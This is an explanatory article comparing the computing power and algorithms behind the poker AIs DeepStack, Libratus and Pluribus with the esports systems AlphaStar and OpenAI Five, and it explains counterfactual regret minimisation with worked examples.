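# Algorithms and computing power in superhuman poker and esports AI

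## The games, the systems and the argument drawn from them

Between the end of 2016 and the end of 2019, five AI systems reached professional level or better in games where players hide information from one another. Three played poker: DeepStack, from a group centred on the University of Alberta; Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University; and Pluribus, from Carnegie Mellon and Facebook. The other two played esports, video games with professional players and prize money. DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five played Dota 2. The poker systems relied on algorithms designed for games with hidden information, and Pluribus trained on a single server. The esports systems learned from enormous numbers of practice games on hundreds or thousands of specialised processors. Facebook AI (2019) credited the low cost of Pluribus to better algorithms. If so, the result bears on how fast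 AI can improve when the supply of computing power does not grow.

### The games

No-limit Texas hold'em is the most popular form of poker. In the two-player version, called heads-up, each player holds two private cards that the other cannot see. Five public cards then come face up in three stages, with a round of betting before the first stage and after each one. A player who faces a bet can fold (give up the pot), call (match the bet) or raise, and "no-limit" means that a raise can be as large as the player's whole stack of chips. If nobody folds, the better five-card hand wins the pot. Each hand starts with two forced bets, a big blind from one player and a small blind, half as large, from the other. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes a research format in which the big blind is 100 chips and each player starts every hand with 20,000. Performance is measured by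 the average result over thousands of hands, because winning a single hand means very little.

Six-player hold'em keeps these rules but adds four opponents, so ten private cards are hidden from each player instead of two. It is the format people play most. Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that Pluribus took 20 seconds a hand, roughly twice the human pace, which suggests that professionals take about 40 seconds. Success again means chips won per hand over a long run, and a player can come out ahead without beating every opponent.

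StarCraft II is a real-time war game, usually played one against one in competition. Each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), starts with a small base and a few workers, gathers resources, and builds an army. A player who loses every building loses the game. Players see only what their own units can see, so they have to scout to find the enemy's army and buildings. A game lasts about ten minutes and contains thousands of actions. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues put the number of possible actions at each step at about 10^26.

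In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls one hero, chosen before the game from a pool of 117, and a team wins by destroying a structure called the ancient in the other team's base. Each team sees only the ground near its own units and buildings; "fog of war" covers the rest. A game lasts about 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) reports that OpenAI Five made about 20,000 decisions per game, compared with about 80 moves in a game of chess and 150 in Go.

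### Some game theory and some machine learning

Heads-up poker is a zero-sum game, so if one player wins 100 chips, the other loses 100. One-on-one StarCraft is also zero-sum, since one side's win is the other's defeat. Dota 2 has ten players, but Brown and Sandholm treat it as a two-player zero-sum game because teammates want the same thing and can communicate freely. Six-player poker can't be simplified this way because, although wins and losses still sum to zero, each player has separate interests.

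Poker is an imperfect-information game because players can't see their opponents' cards, whereas chess players see the whole position. If a player holds two aces before any public cards appear, the opponent could hold any of the 1,225 pairs that the other 50 cards allow. These 1,225 situations form a single information set because the player can't tell them apart and has to choose one way of acting for all of them. Heads-up no-limit hold'em has about 10^160 information sets, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*.

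In rock-paper-scissors, always throwing rock is a pure strategy, and choosing among the three throws at random is a mixed strategy. Good poker requires a mixed strategy, because a player who bets heavily only with strong cards makes it easy for the opponent to fold, and a player who bluffs every time soon gets called. More generally, Brown and Sandholm write in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that the value of an action depends on the probability with which the player takes it. In chess, by contrast, a good move stays good however often a player makes it.

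If both players throw rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so their strategies form a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does, as long as the players take turns in any seat that has an advantage. It cannot win on average in rock-paper-scissors either, but it can in poker, because human opponents make mistakes and the equilibrium player gains from those mistakes without having to notice them.

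The guarantee disappears with more than two players. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from everyone else. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player chooses a position from a different equilibrium, the players will probably not end up evenly spaced. Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed for a six-player poker program that beat strong humans in practice, rather than one that found an equilibrium.

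Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of equilibrium. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who knows this throws paper every time, wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, and so gains a quarter of a point per round on average. An equilibrium player would lose nothing on average, so the exploitability is a quarter of a point. A highly exploitable strategy can still win matches if no opponent finds its weakness.

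A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, for example "with these cards, after this bet, fold 20% of the time, call 50% and raise 30%". In OpenAI Five, a neural network computes these probabilities from everything it has observed in the game so far. One way to find a good policy is self-play, in which the program starts out at random, plays copies of itself, and shifts towards whatever worked. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) uses rock-paper-scissors to show how this can go wrong. If one agent favours rock, its successor learns to favour paper, the next learns to favour scissors, and the one after that returns to rock, so each agent beats the last without any overall progress. DeepMind dealt with this problem by training a league of agents. In counterfactual regret minimisation, the family of algorithms behind the poker systems, the average strategy provably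 converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

Pluribus computed a rough strategy for the entire game over eight days, then refined it during play with searches that took between 1 and 33 seconds each. The eight days count as training compute and the searches as computation during play. OpenAI Five did all its heavy computation in training. During a match, it ran its network about every 0.13 seconds and took an action from the output, with no search.

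### What the five systems achieved

Poker researchers state results in milli-big-blinds per game (mbb/g), the average number of thousandths of a big blind that a player wins per hand. Someone who folds every hand pays the big blind half the time and the small blind the other half, so they lose 750 mbb/g. Professionals regard a win rate of 50 mbb/g as sizable, but luck can hide a difference of that size for a very long time. In 2015 a program called Claudico lost to a team of professionals by 91 mbb/g, and Moravčík and colleagues cite the match as evidence that even 80,000 hands may not separate players of clearly different skill. The tests of DeepStack and Pluribus therefore used AIVAT, a statistical method that removes much of the luck without biasing the estimate. For instance, it subtracts part of a program's winnings when the program gets very strong cards.

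DeepStack played first, against 33 professionals from 17 countries recruited by the International Federation of Poker. Each agreed to play 3,000 hands online in November and December 2016, but only 11 finished. The professionals played 44,852 hands in total, and DeepStack won 492 mbb/g, or 486 after the correction for luck, which is more than 20 standard deviations from zero. Among the 11 who finished, DeepStack beat ten by a statistically significant margin and led the other by 70 mbb/g, which could be chance. Moravčík and colleagues also tested the program with a technique that looks for exploitable weaknesses. Several older programs lost more than 3,000 mbb/g to this technique, about four times what a player loses by folding every hand, but DeepStack lost nothing to it.

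DeepStack's margin of nearly 500 mbb/g is enormous, but part of it is surely due to its opponents. Brown and Sandholm object that these players did not specialise in heads-up play, and that nobody had shown DeepStack beating the best earlier programs.

Libratus played 120,000 hands against four specialists, Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, in January 2017. The match took place over 20 days in a Pittsburgh casino, and the four played for shares of a $200,000 purse. Libratus beat each of them individually and won overall by 147 mbb/g, or 0.147 of a big blind per hand. Carnegie Mellon University reported a final lead of $1,766,250 in chips, which is $14.72 a hand with a $100 big blind. The p-value was 0.0002, assuming the hands were independent. They were not quite independent, because the professionals studied the program together in the evenings and the program patched its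 three worst flaws overnight. Even so, this is the most convincing of the five results, because the opponents were specialists with money at stake and nearly three weeks to look for weaknesses.

Pluribus won by a smaller margin in 2019. Thirteen professionals, each with more than $1 million in career winnings, took turns filling five seats against one copy of the program for 10,000 hands over 12 days. Pluribus won 48 mbb/g with a standard error of 25. Brown and Sandholm report a p-value of 0.028 (Facebook AI gave 0.021) from a one-tailed test. A two-tailed test would roughly double the 0.028, putting it just above the usual 0.05 threshold. In a second experiment, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which could not collude. Together they lost 32 mbb/g, with a standard error of 15 and a p-value of 0.014. Linus Loeliger, whom many consider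 the best six-player specialist, played the same format after the paper had gone to press. He lost 5 mbb/g with a standard error of 10, which is statistically a draw. Scientific American's *Humans Fold* pointed out that Pluribus's win rate was below those of Libratus and DeepStack, though Brown still called the performance superhuman. The evidence supports him for elite professionals in general but is inconclusive for Loeliger.

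AlphaStar's result, by contrast, is a rating on the public ladder. Its final version played 30 games with each race on Battle.net, the game's matchmaking service, using anonymous accounts. A professional had approved the limits on its camera view and speed of action. It earned ratings of 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg, all in Grandmaster, the top league, and above 99.8% of ranked players. That comparison covered about 90,000 players on the European server, so up to 180 players on that server alone could have rated as high or higher. AlphaStar did not consistently beat the best humans. Vinyals and colleagues note that their test does not directly measure how well it would play against opponents who faced it repeatedly and looked for its faults. Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a professional who advised DeepMind, said he could still spot some of its weaknesses. An earlier version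 had beaten MaNa and another professional, Dario "TLO" Wünsch, in January 2019, according to the technology publisher Packt, but DeepMind later tightened the limits on the system.

On April 13, 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in a best-of-three match at a reduced version of Dota 2. Both sides had to choose from 17 of the 117 heroes, items that let a player control several units at once were excluded, and hand-written scripts made some of the program's decisions, such as the order in which its heroes bought items. Two games are also a very small sample, and if the teams were evenly matched, a given side would win 2–0 one time in four.

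OpenAI then opened the system to the public for four days, which provided better evidence. OpenAI Five played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4% of them. Berner and colleagues counted abandoned games as wins, and these made up 3,140 of the 7,215 wins, but excluding them lowers the rate only to 99.0%. The system's 42 losses were to 29 teams, so some teams beat it more than once. A few months later, Brown and Sandholm said that humans had learned to beat both the Dota and the StarCraft systems as they gained experience, possibly because neither system's training guaranteed convergence to an equilibrium. The Grandmaster version of AlphaStar had not yet appeared, so their remark about StarCraft applies to its predecessor.

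### The argument

Put the poker results beside the esports results and an argument suggests itself. It has four steps:

1. Superhuman poker turned out to need only modest computing power.
2. StarCraft II and Dota 2 needed vast amounts of it.
3. The difference is due to better algorithms on the poker side.
4. So new ideas, and not only more hardware, can set the pace at which AI crosses the human range, the span of skill from a beginner to the best human player.

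Facebook AI made most of this case when it announced Pluribus. It attributed the low training cost, under $150, to algorithmic improvements, and contrasted it with other milestones that had cost millions of dollars. It also offered Pluribus as evidence against the worry that only teams with millions to spend on computing would lead AI research. The announcement does not discuss the human range, but the fourth step extends the case naturally. If a better algorithm can replace a thousandfold increase in computing, a program might go from amateur to champion in the year somebody finds the algorithm, without waiting for chips to get cheaper.

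The best support for the third step comes from comparing two poker systems. Libratus used around 15 million core-hours (one processor core running for one hour) to develop its strategies, and Pluribus used 12,400 for the blueprint of a game with more players, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019). The same two researchers built both systems two years apart, too little time for hardware to improve a thousandfold. The second step is weaker. Berner and colleagues call scale the key ingredient of their success, but their heavy use of computing doesn't show that Dota 2 required it.

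There are three rival explanations for the gap. One is that poker is an easier game for a computer. A hand ends after a few decisions, Pluribus considered at most 14 bet sizes at each one, and a program can simulate the rules exactly with little computation. An AlphaStar agent had to take thousands of actions, each chosen from a vast number of options, before it learned whether it had won. But poker is not easier by every measure. Heads-up hold'em has about as many decision points as Go, within about ten orders of magnitude of a 170-digit number, and computers mastered it later than Go.

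Better hardware is another possible explanation, but it cannot account for much of the difference between Pluribus and OpenAI Five, since both date from 2019 and Pluribus used no graphics processors. It could matter in comparisons across time, between the 2019 systems and the much cheaper ones of 2025 and 2026. The fourth step, a claim about pace, depends on such comparisons.

The achievements may also be too unequal to compare. Pluribus beat elite professionals at the full game, AlphaStar stopped short of the best players, and OpenAI Five won with a seventh of the heroes. This seems to help the argument, since mastering all of Dota 2 would presumably have taken OpenAI more computing power and widened the gap. But the comparison could also weaken the argument if human experts are further from perfect play in poker than in esports. Elias thought Pluribus's main strength was its use of mixed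 strategies, which people also attempt but mostly cannot carry out randomly. If Pluribus passed the best humans partly because they are bad at being random, its task was easier, and that might be part of why poker took so little computing power.

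## How much computation each system used

The five systems' developers reported computation in different units: core-hours for Libratus and Pluribus, core-years for DeepStack, processors and days for AlphaStar, and petaflop/s-days for OpenAI Five. Comparisons usually use the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI training runs, has published FLOP estimates for all five.

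In the table, "est." marks an estimate, either Epoch AI's or one calculated below. A "ceiling" is the total computation if every processor had run at top speed throughout. The other figures come from the developers or their computing centre, except OpenAI Five's FLOP total, which is a direct conversion of a reported number.

| System | Training hardware | Training time | Training compute as reported | FLOP | Cost | Hardware during play |
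|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack | 6,144 CPU cores, then 20 GPUs | about 3 weeks (est.) | over 175 core-years plus half a GPU-year | 1.4 × 10^19 (est.); ceiling 3 × 10^20 (est.) | $24,000 (est.) | 1 GPU |
| Libratus | about 4,700 cores of a supercomputer | 2 months | about 15 million core-hours | 5.5 × 10^20 (est.); ceiling 2 × 10^21 (est.) | $174,000 (est.) | 1,400 cores |
| Pluribus | one 64-core server | 8 days | 12,400 core-hours | 6.6 × 10^16 (est.); ceiling 1.6 × 10^18 (est.) | about $144 | 28 cores |
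| AlphaStar | 384 TPUs | 44 days | 12 agents × 32 TPUs × 44 days | 6 × 10^22 or 2 × 10^23 (est.) | $0.8 million or $3.2 million (est.) | 1 desktop GPU (January 2019 version) |
| OpenAI Five | up to 1,536 GPUs for learning, plus others to play the games | 180 days over 10 months | 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days | 6.7 × 10^22 | $3 million to $10 million (est.) | 5 copies of one network, about 10^10 FLOP per second (est.) |

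### Converting the esports figures

OpenAI Five's total is the easiest to calculate. Berner and colleagues report 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) per second for a day of 86,400 seconds, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. The total is therefore about 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP, with a range of 6.2 × 10^22 to 7.1 × 10^22.

Estimating AlphaStar's computation takes more steps. DeepMind trained 12 agents for 44 days, each on 32 third-generation tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's processors for neural networks. That is 384 TPUs for 3.8 million seconds, or 1.46 billion TPU-seconds. Converting this to FLOP requires the top speed of a TPU and the share of that speed the program achieved. A common assumption is 33%, because processors spend much of their time waiting for data.

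The top speed is harder to settle, because "TPU" can mean a single chip or a board that carries four of them. Google has rated the chip at 123 trillion operations per second and the board at 420 trillion (a little less than four chips' worth). The two readings give:

- Chip: 1.46 × 10^9 seconds × 1.23 × 10^14 per second × 0.33 = 5.9 × 10^22 FLOP
- Board: 1.46 × 10^9 seconds × 4.2 × 10^14 per second × 0.33 = 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP

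Epoch AI's estimate of 1.1 × 10^23 falls between them. So AlphaStar used either about as much computation as OpenAI Five or about three times as much. This difference hardly matters for a comparison with poker, where the gaps are factors of hundreds or thousands.

### Converting the poker figures

Libratus ran on Bridges, a machine at the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center. Some reports put Libratus's total at 19 or 25 million core-hours instead of 15 million. Timing explains part of the difference. Feldman (2017), in *Bridges Supercomputer Used to Build AI Model for Beating Humans at Poker*, gave the 15 million figure the day after the match began and said Libratus would keep using Bridges throughout the match.

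But the match can't account for all of the difference. Sandholm and Brown (2017), in *Science AMA Series*, put the hardware at about 4,704 cores (196 × 24). If all of them had run continuously for the 20-day match, they would have added 2.3 million core-hours, bringing the total to about 17 million. The larger totals probably include experiments and test runs.

According to the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *Life Isn’t Chess—Times Six*, Libratus used its 15 million core-hours over two months, but 4,704 cores running continuously for two months would use only 6.9 million. Either Libratus had more cores for part of that time or the 15 million covers a longer period.

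Core-hours can be converted into an upper limit on FLOP by assuming that every core ran at its peak rate. Fifteen million core-hours are 5.4 × 10^10 core-seconds. Each core in Bridges's regular nodes ran at 2.3 billion cycles per second and could perform at most 16 double-precision operations per cycle, or 3.7 × 10^10 per second. The upper limit is therefore 2 × 10^21 FLOP. The same calculation for Pluribus, whose training server had slightly slower cores, gives 1.6 × 10^18.

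The true totals must be far lower, because memory access, rather than arithmetic, limits the speed of counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). The algorithm keeps a running score for each action in each situation. It plays through simulated hands and adjusts the scores for the situations that come up, fetching a few scores and doing a handful of sums at each decision. Pluribus's table of scores took up a little under half a terabyte, thousands of times more than a processor can hold in its fast internal memory, so most scores had to be fetched from main memory. Each of those fetches takes very roughly 100 nanoseconds, in which a core at top speed could have done 3,700 operations. Brown and Sandholm also explain in the supplement to their paper that Pluribus stored its scores as whole numbers, so many of CFR's sums don't count as floating-point operations.

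Epoch AI allows for this unevenly in its estimates, which are 28% of the ceiling for Libratus and 4% for Pluribus. That implies 10 billion useful operations per core per second for Libratus and 1.5 billion for Pluribus, although both programs ran variants of the same algorithm on the same supercomputer. I can see no good reason in the programs themselves for a sevenfold difference, and it more likely comes from the methods of estimation. It inflates the ratio between the two programs, which is about 8,300 in Epoch AI's FLOP but about 1,200 in core-hours. Core-hours are the better unit for comparing two programs on the same machine.

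Almost all of DeepStack's computing went into making training examples. Moravčík and colleagues generated ten million random poker situations with four public cards showing and solved them approximately, which took over 175 core-years, or 1.5 million core-hours. They then used half a GPU-year to solve another million situations with three public cards showing. Training the neural networks on the solutions took only two days on a single GPU. If the cores were as fast as those in Bridges and the GPUs as fast as the gaming card that DeepStack used in play, the total would be at most about 3 × 10^20 FLOP. Epoch AI's figure is much lower, at 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP. Epoch AI lists 20 processors, which matches the number of GPUs, so its figure may leave out the 6,144 CPU cores.

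### Computation during play

Training totals exclude the computation the poker programs did during play. Libratus used 1,400 cores during its match and Pluribus used 28, while DeepStack took an average of three seconds per decision on one GPU. Even for Libratus, running 1,400 cores around the clock for 20 days would add only 672,000 core-hours, less than 5% of its training total of 15 million.

OpenAI Five needed very little computation to play. Its network had about 159 million parameters, and a network of this kind performs roughly two operations per parameter each time it runs. Five copies, each running 7.5 times a second, therefore needed about 12 billion operations per second, which a single core of the Bridges supercomputer could perform at top speed.

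### Dollars

The $144 for Pluribus is what 12,400 core-hours would have cost in 2019 at spot rates, the discounted rates for cloud servers that the provider can take back at short notice. Brown and Sandholm had free use of Bridges through a peer-reviewed allocation. At the same rate of 1.16 cents per core-hour, Libratus would have cost $174,000 and DeepStack's CPU time $18,000.

The Register's *Thought you were good at StarCraft?* estimated that AlphaStar's computation cost $3,244,032, based on 384 TPUs running for 44 days at Google's price of $8 an hour. It took each TPU to be a board with eight cores. If DeepMind meant chips, the cost falls to a quarter of that, about $811,000. DeepMind and Google have the same parent company, so DeepMind presumably paid less than either figure.

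OpenAI Five's cost is the least certain. The number of GPUs devoted to learning varied between about 512 and 1,536, so 180 days of training took somewhere between 2.2 million and 6.6 million GPU-hours. At an assumed $1.50 per GPU-hour, that is $3.3 million to $10 million. The estimate leaves out the GPUs that chose the moves in practice games and the CPUs that ran copies of Dota 2. (The same assumed price adds about $6,600 for DeepStack's GPUs.)

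Dollar costs can be compared across any kind of hardware, and they include cores that are waiting for memory. But prices change from year to year, and Pluribus's figure uses a spot price while AlphaStar's uses a list price, which can be several times higher for the same machine. The choice of unit also makes a large difference to the comparison. OpenAI Five cost between 23,000 and 69,000 times as much as Pluribus in dollars, but used a million times as much computation by Epoch AI's FLOP figures. Much of the difference between those ratios is due to how little arithmetic CFR does per core-hour.

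### What the totals leave out

Developing Pluribus cost more than $144, which covers only one successful run of the finished program. That program depended on earlier ones. For example, Brown and Sandholm chose by hand which bet sizes Pluribus would consider, based on the sizes that previous versions had ended up using. The $144 excludes the cost of those versions and of the code reused from Sandholm's laboratory, which had been working on computer poker for more than 16 years.

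Paying the professionals who tested the program cost $56,000, nearly 400 times as much as training it. According to Carnegie Mellon University, 13 professionals divided $50,000, Elias and Ferguson received $2,000 each, and Ferguson got another $2,000 for doing better than Elias. Testing was too expensive for Brown and Sandholm to measure how much each of their innovations contributed, because each measurement would have needed a great many hands.

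OpenAI Five's total is more inclusive because the team made over twenty major changes to the program and the game's rules during a single long run. A second run from scratch on the final version needed only about a fifth as much computation, so the 770 petaflop/s-days include much of what would count as development for Pluribus. The total still omits some work. The run lasted 296 days but contained only 180 days of training, which Berner and colleagues attribute to restarts and reverts, and they also mention many failed attempts at changing the network.

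None of the five totals includes labour. The Pluribus paper has two authors and the OpenAI Five paper has 25, and Pluribus's $144 computing cost would not cover a researcher's pay for a day. AlphaStar also benefited from the public's unpaid labour, because it began by imitating recorded games between human players. The poker programs and OpenAI Five did not learn from human games, though OpenAI Five's developers built their knowledge of Dota 2 into its rewards and scripts.

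### Was poker cheap?

Libratus needed a supercomputer and about 1,200 times as many core-hours as Pluribus. At the prices above, OpenAI Five's computation cost only 19 to 57 times as much as that of Libratus, so the gap between the two poker programs is larger than the gap between Libratus and the Dota 2 system. The evidence in early 2017 suggested that beating professionals at no-limit hold'em took enormous computing power. "I don’t think anybody thought it would be that cheap," Brown said of Pluribus in the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's account.

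The factor of 1,200 may be too high. If the final version of Libratus took closer to 7 million core-hours, the ratio falls to about 560. Libratus may also have used more computation than it needed. In the third round of betting, its blueprint sorted the possible hands into 2.5 million groups, while Pluribus used 200 and relied on better search during play to fill in the detail. OpenAI Five may also have used more than it needed, since its second run took less computation.

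More computing also didn't reliably produce better poker. Feldman reports that Claudico, which lost in 2015, used 2 to 3 million core-hours, and Pluribus won with less than a hundredth of that. So the first step of the argument, that superhuman poker needs only modest computing power, is true only with the methods of 2019. It can't independently support the third step, which credits the low computing requirement to better algorithms, because it already depends on those algorithms.

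Timing also complicates the comparison between Pluribus and the esports systems. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar were the first programs to reach their level at their games, whereas the designers of Pluribus had already built Libratus and knew which parts of it they could leave out. Libratus is the closer counterpart to OpenAI Five, which used a few dozen times as much computation as Libratus but tens of thousands of times as much as Pluribus.

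## Finding an equilibrium by minimising regret

DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus relied on CFR. The running scores that took up so much of Pluribus's memory measure regret. A player's regret for an action is how much more they would have won by choosing it if everyone else's choices had stayed the same. CFR turns these regrets into a strategy using a rule simple enough to work through by hand.

### Regret matching

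*An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) explains regret matching with rock-paper-scissors played for a dollar a round. Suppose you play rock, your opponent plays paper, and you lose a dollar. Paper would have drawn, so your regret for paper is 1. Scissors would have won a dollar instead of losing one, so your regret for scissors is 2. Your regret for rock is 0, because you played it. Regret matching picks the next action with probabilities proportional to the positive regrets, so you now play paper with probability 1/3, scissors with probability 2/3, and rock with probability 0.

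Say you then throw scissors and your opponent throws rock. The new regrets are 1 for rock, 2 for paper and 0 for scissors. Adding them to the old ones gives totals of 1, 3 and 2, so you next play rock with probability 1/6, paper with 1/2 and scissors with 1/3. An action with a negative total gets probability zero, and if no total is positive, all actions are equally likely.

The strategy for any single round can be bad, as when you gave up rock altogether after one round. When two copies of the program play each other, their strategies can also cycle, as in DeepMind's example. But their average strategies over all rounds approach equilibrium.

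Suppose that after many rounds player 1 has won v per round on average, and neither player's average regret exceeds some small number ε. Then no fixed strategy wins more than v + ε per round against player 2's average strategy. Player 2 has lost v per round, so every fixed strategy loses at least v − ε per round against player 1's average strategy. If both players use their average strategies, player 1 therefore wins between v − ε and v + ε per round, and neither player can gain more than 2ε by switching. This makes the average strategies an equilibrium to within 2ε. The proof applies only to the average strategies, and it requires one player's winnings to equal the other's losses.

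Finding an equilibrium this way also requires average regret to shrink. Tammelin, Burch and colleagues credit the mathematician David Blackwell with the guarantee in *Solving Heads-Up Limit Texas Hold'em*. If payoffs span a range Δ and there are A actions, average regret after T rounds is at most Δ√A/√T. In rock-paper-scissors played for $1 a round, that is 2√3/√T, or about 3.5 cents after 10,000 rounds. Halving this bound takes four times as many rounds.

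### From one decision to a whole game

Poker involves many linked decisions. In 2007, *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, by Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, showed that a program can run regret matching separately at each information set, rather than treating every complete plan for the game as a single action. With three actions at each of ten information sets, the program needs only 30 running totals, whereas there are 59,049 complete plans. With a hundred information sets, there are about 5 × 10^47 plans.

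To do this, the program needs a value for each action at each information set. The counterfactual value of action a at information set I is

v(I, a) = Σ q(h) × u(h, a)

The sum covers every game state h in I, or every combination of hidden cards that the player can't rule out. The term q(h) is the probability that the deal and the other players' choices lead to h. The term u(h, a) is the player's expected payoff from taking action a in that state if everyone then follows their current strategies. The value is "counterfactual" because q(h) leaves out the player's own earlier choices, as if the player had been trying to get to I. If q(h) included them, an information set the player currently avoids would have no weight, and the program would never detect that the set had become worth reaching.

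Kuhn poker, a toy game with three cards (ace, king and queen), illustrates the formula. Each player puts in one chip and gets one card, and a bet is one more chip. Suppose you hold the king and check, and your opponent bets. The deals king-ace and king-queen (your card first) each have probability 1/6. If your opponent always bets with the ace and bluffs with the queen half the time, q is 1/6 for the ace and 1/12 for the queen.

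- Folding loses one chip in both cases: −1 × (1/6 + 1/12) = −1/4.
- Calling loses two chips to the ace and wins two from the queen: (−2 × 1/6) + (2 × 1/12) = −1/6.

If you currently call half the time, the value of your strategy, v(I), is the average of these two values, −5/24. The counterfactual regret for an action is v(I, a) − v(I), which is +1/24 for calling and −1/24 for folding, so you will call more often. That makes bluffing worse for your opponent, whose own regrets then lead them to bluff less. If the bluffing rate falls to one in three, calling and folding both have a value of −2/9, and you have no reason to prefer either.

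CFR does this at every information set, adds up the regrets over all iterations so far, and sets the next strategy by regret matching:

next probability of a = R⁺(I, a) / Σ R⁺(I, b)

Here R⁺ is the total regret, with negative totals counted as zero, and the sum runs over all the actions b available at I. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret for the whole game is never more than the sum of the positive regrets at the separate information sets. With N information sets for that player, this gives

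average regret ≤ Δ × N × √A / √T

The bound guarantees that CFR eventually approaches an equilibrium, but it was experiments that showed CFR was fast enough to be practical for poker. Zinkevich and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simplified version of two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker in which every bet has a fixed size. Their version had 57 million information sets. After two billion full iterations, the bound still allows an average regret of more than 50,000 big blinds a hand, in a game where nobody can lose more than 24, although they also derived a tighter bound specific to poker. In their experiment, after two billion iterations that each took less computation than a full one, the strategy was exploitable for only 2.2 mbb/g within the simplified game. The bound also implies that the number of iterations needed should grow with the square of the number of information sets,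 but in their experiments it grew only in proportion. Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Lazy-CFR*, note that CFR generally does much better than its known bound and that its performance is not fully understood.

### Cutting the work

Each iteration of the original algorithm goes through the entire game tree, which had 1.65 × 10^12 states in the simplified game that Zinkevich and colleagues used. They avoided this by dealing one set of cards at random per iteration and updating only the 18,496 states possible with those cards. One processor core could do about 750 such iterations a second. After 200 million iterations, which took less than two days on four processors, the strategy was exploitable for less than 13 mbb/g, even though the program had visited each state fewer than 2.5 times on average.

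Pluribus took sampling further. On each iteration it picked one player, tried all of that player's actions except some that it pruned, and drew the cards and everyone else's actions at random. *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games* explains that Libratus and Pluribus had to use sampling for their blueprints because the game tree was too large for even a moderate number of full passes.

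CFR+, which Oskari Tammelin introduced in 2014, resets negative regret totals to zero after every iteration. In ordinary CFR, an action that has done badly for a thousand iterations has a large negative total, and if it suddenly becomes the best choice, the program won't try it until later gains have cancelled that total. With CFR+, the program can try it again at once. CFR+ also gives later iterations more weight in the average strategy. Tammelin and colleagues compared the two algorithms on a version of matching pennies, a game with two actions per player. CFR took 3,539 iterations to reach an exploitability of 0.001 and CFR+ took 343. On random games with 1,000 actions per player, the figures were 510 and 83. The proven bound is no better for CFR+, so this speed-up is another experimental result.

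Early mistakes cause a different delay. *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) gives the example of a choice between three actions that pay 0, 1 and −1,000,000. The first iteration tries all three equally, and the large loss leaves the other two actions with regrets of about 333,333 each. After that, the better one gains on the other by only one point per iteration, and CFR+ needs 471,407 iterations to settle on it. Linear CFR needs only 970, because it multiplies the regrets from iteration t by t, so the first iteration soon counts for almost nothing. Real games are less extreme. In parts of no-limit hold'em, a more carefully tuned version called discounted CFR was usually two or three times as fast as CFR+, but in a small bidding game called Goofspiel it was no faster.

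Linear CFR suited Pluribus because it works with sampling, whereas the changes in CFR+ do not help a program that samples. Brown and Sandholm applied the discount every ten minutes for the first 400 minutes of training and suspect that it made training about three times as fast. After 200 minutes, Pluribus also pruned by ignoring actions with extremely negative regret in 95% of iterations, except in the last betting round or where the action ended the hand. Brown and Sandholm credit their changes to pruning with roughly doubling the speed again. Together these changes would make training about six times as fast, but Pluribus used about 1,200 times fewer core-hours than Libratus. Most of the saving must therefore have come from elsewhere, presumably from the coarser blueprint and the search that made up for it.

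Researchers are still finding faster versions. *Faster Game Solving via Hyperparameter Schedules* (Zhang, McAleer and Sandholm, 2026) discounts early iterations much more heavily, a change that took fewer than 15 lines of code. After 1,000 iterations on ten benchmark games, the best version's exploitability was, on average, 12.5 orders of magnitude lower than that of the best previous algorithm. This improvement is less important for poker than it sounds, because most of the ten games are tiny compared with hold'em, and researchers already regard a poker game as essentially solved at 1 mbb/g. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that in some games the advantage shrinks as the game gets larger.

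### How large a game CFR could solve

| Method | Largest game solved approximately |
|---|---|
| Linear programming, before 2007 | about 10^7 states |
| Other iterative methods, by 2007 | about 10^10 states |
| CFR with sampled cards, 2007 | 1.65 × 10^12 states |
| CFR+, 2015 | all of two-player limit hold'em, 3 × 10^17 to 9 × 10^17 states |

The range in the last row reflects two published counts, 3.16 × 10^17 in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) and 9.17 × 10^17 in Zinkevich and colleagues' paper. Cepheus, the program that solved limit hold'em, reached an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/g. According to Tammelin and colleagues, a lifetime of human play would not be enough to tell it from a perfect player with high confidence. Its regrets and average strategy would have filled 262 tebibytes (about 290 trillion bytes), but the team compressed them to 10.9 tebibytes.

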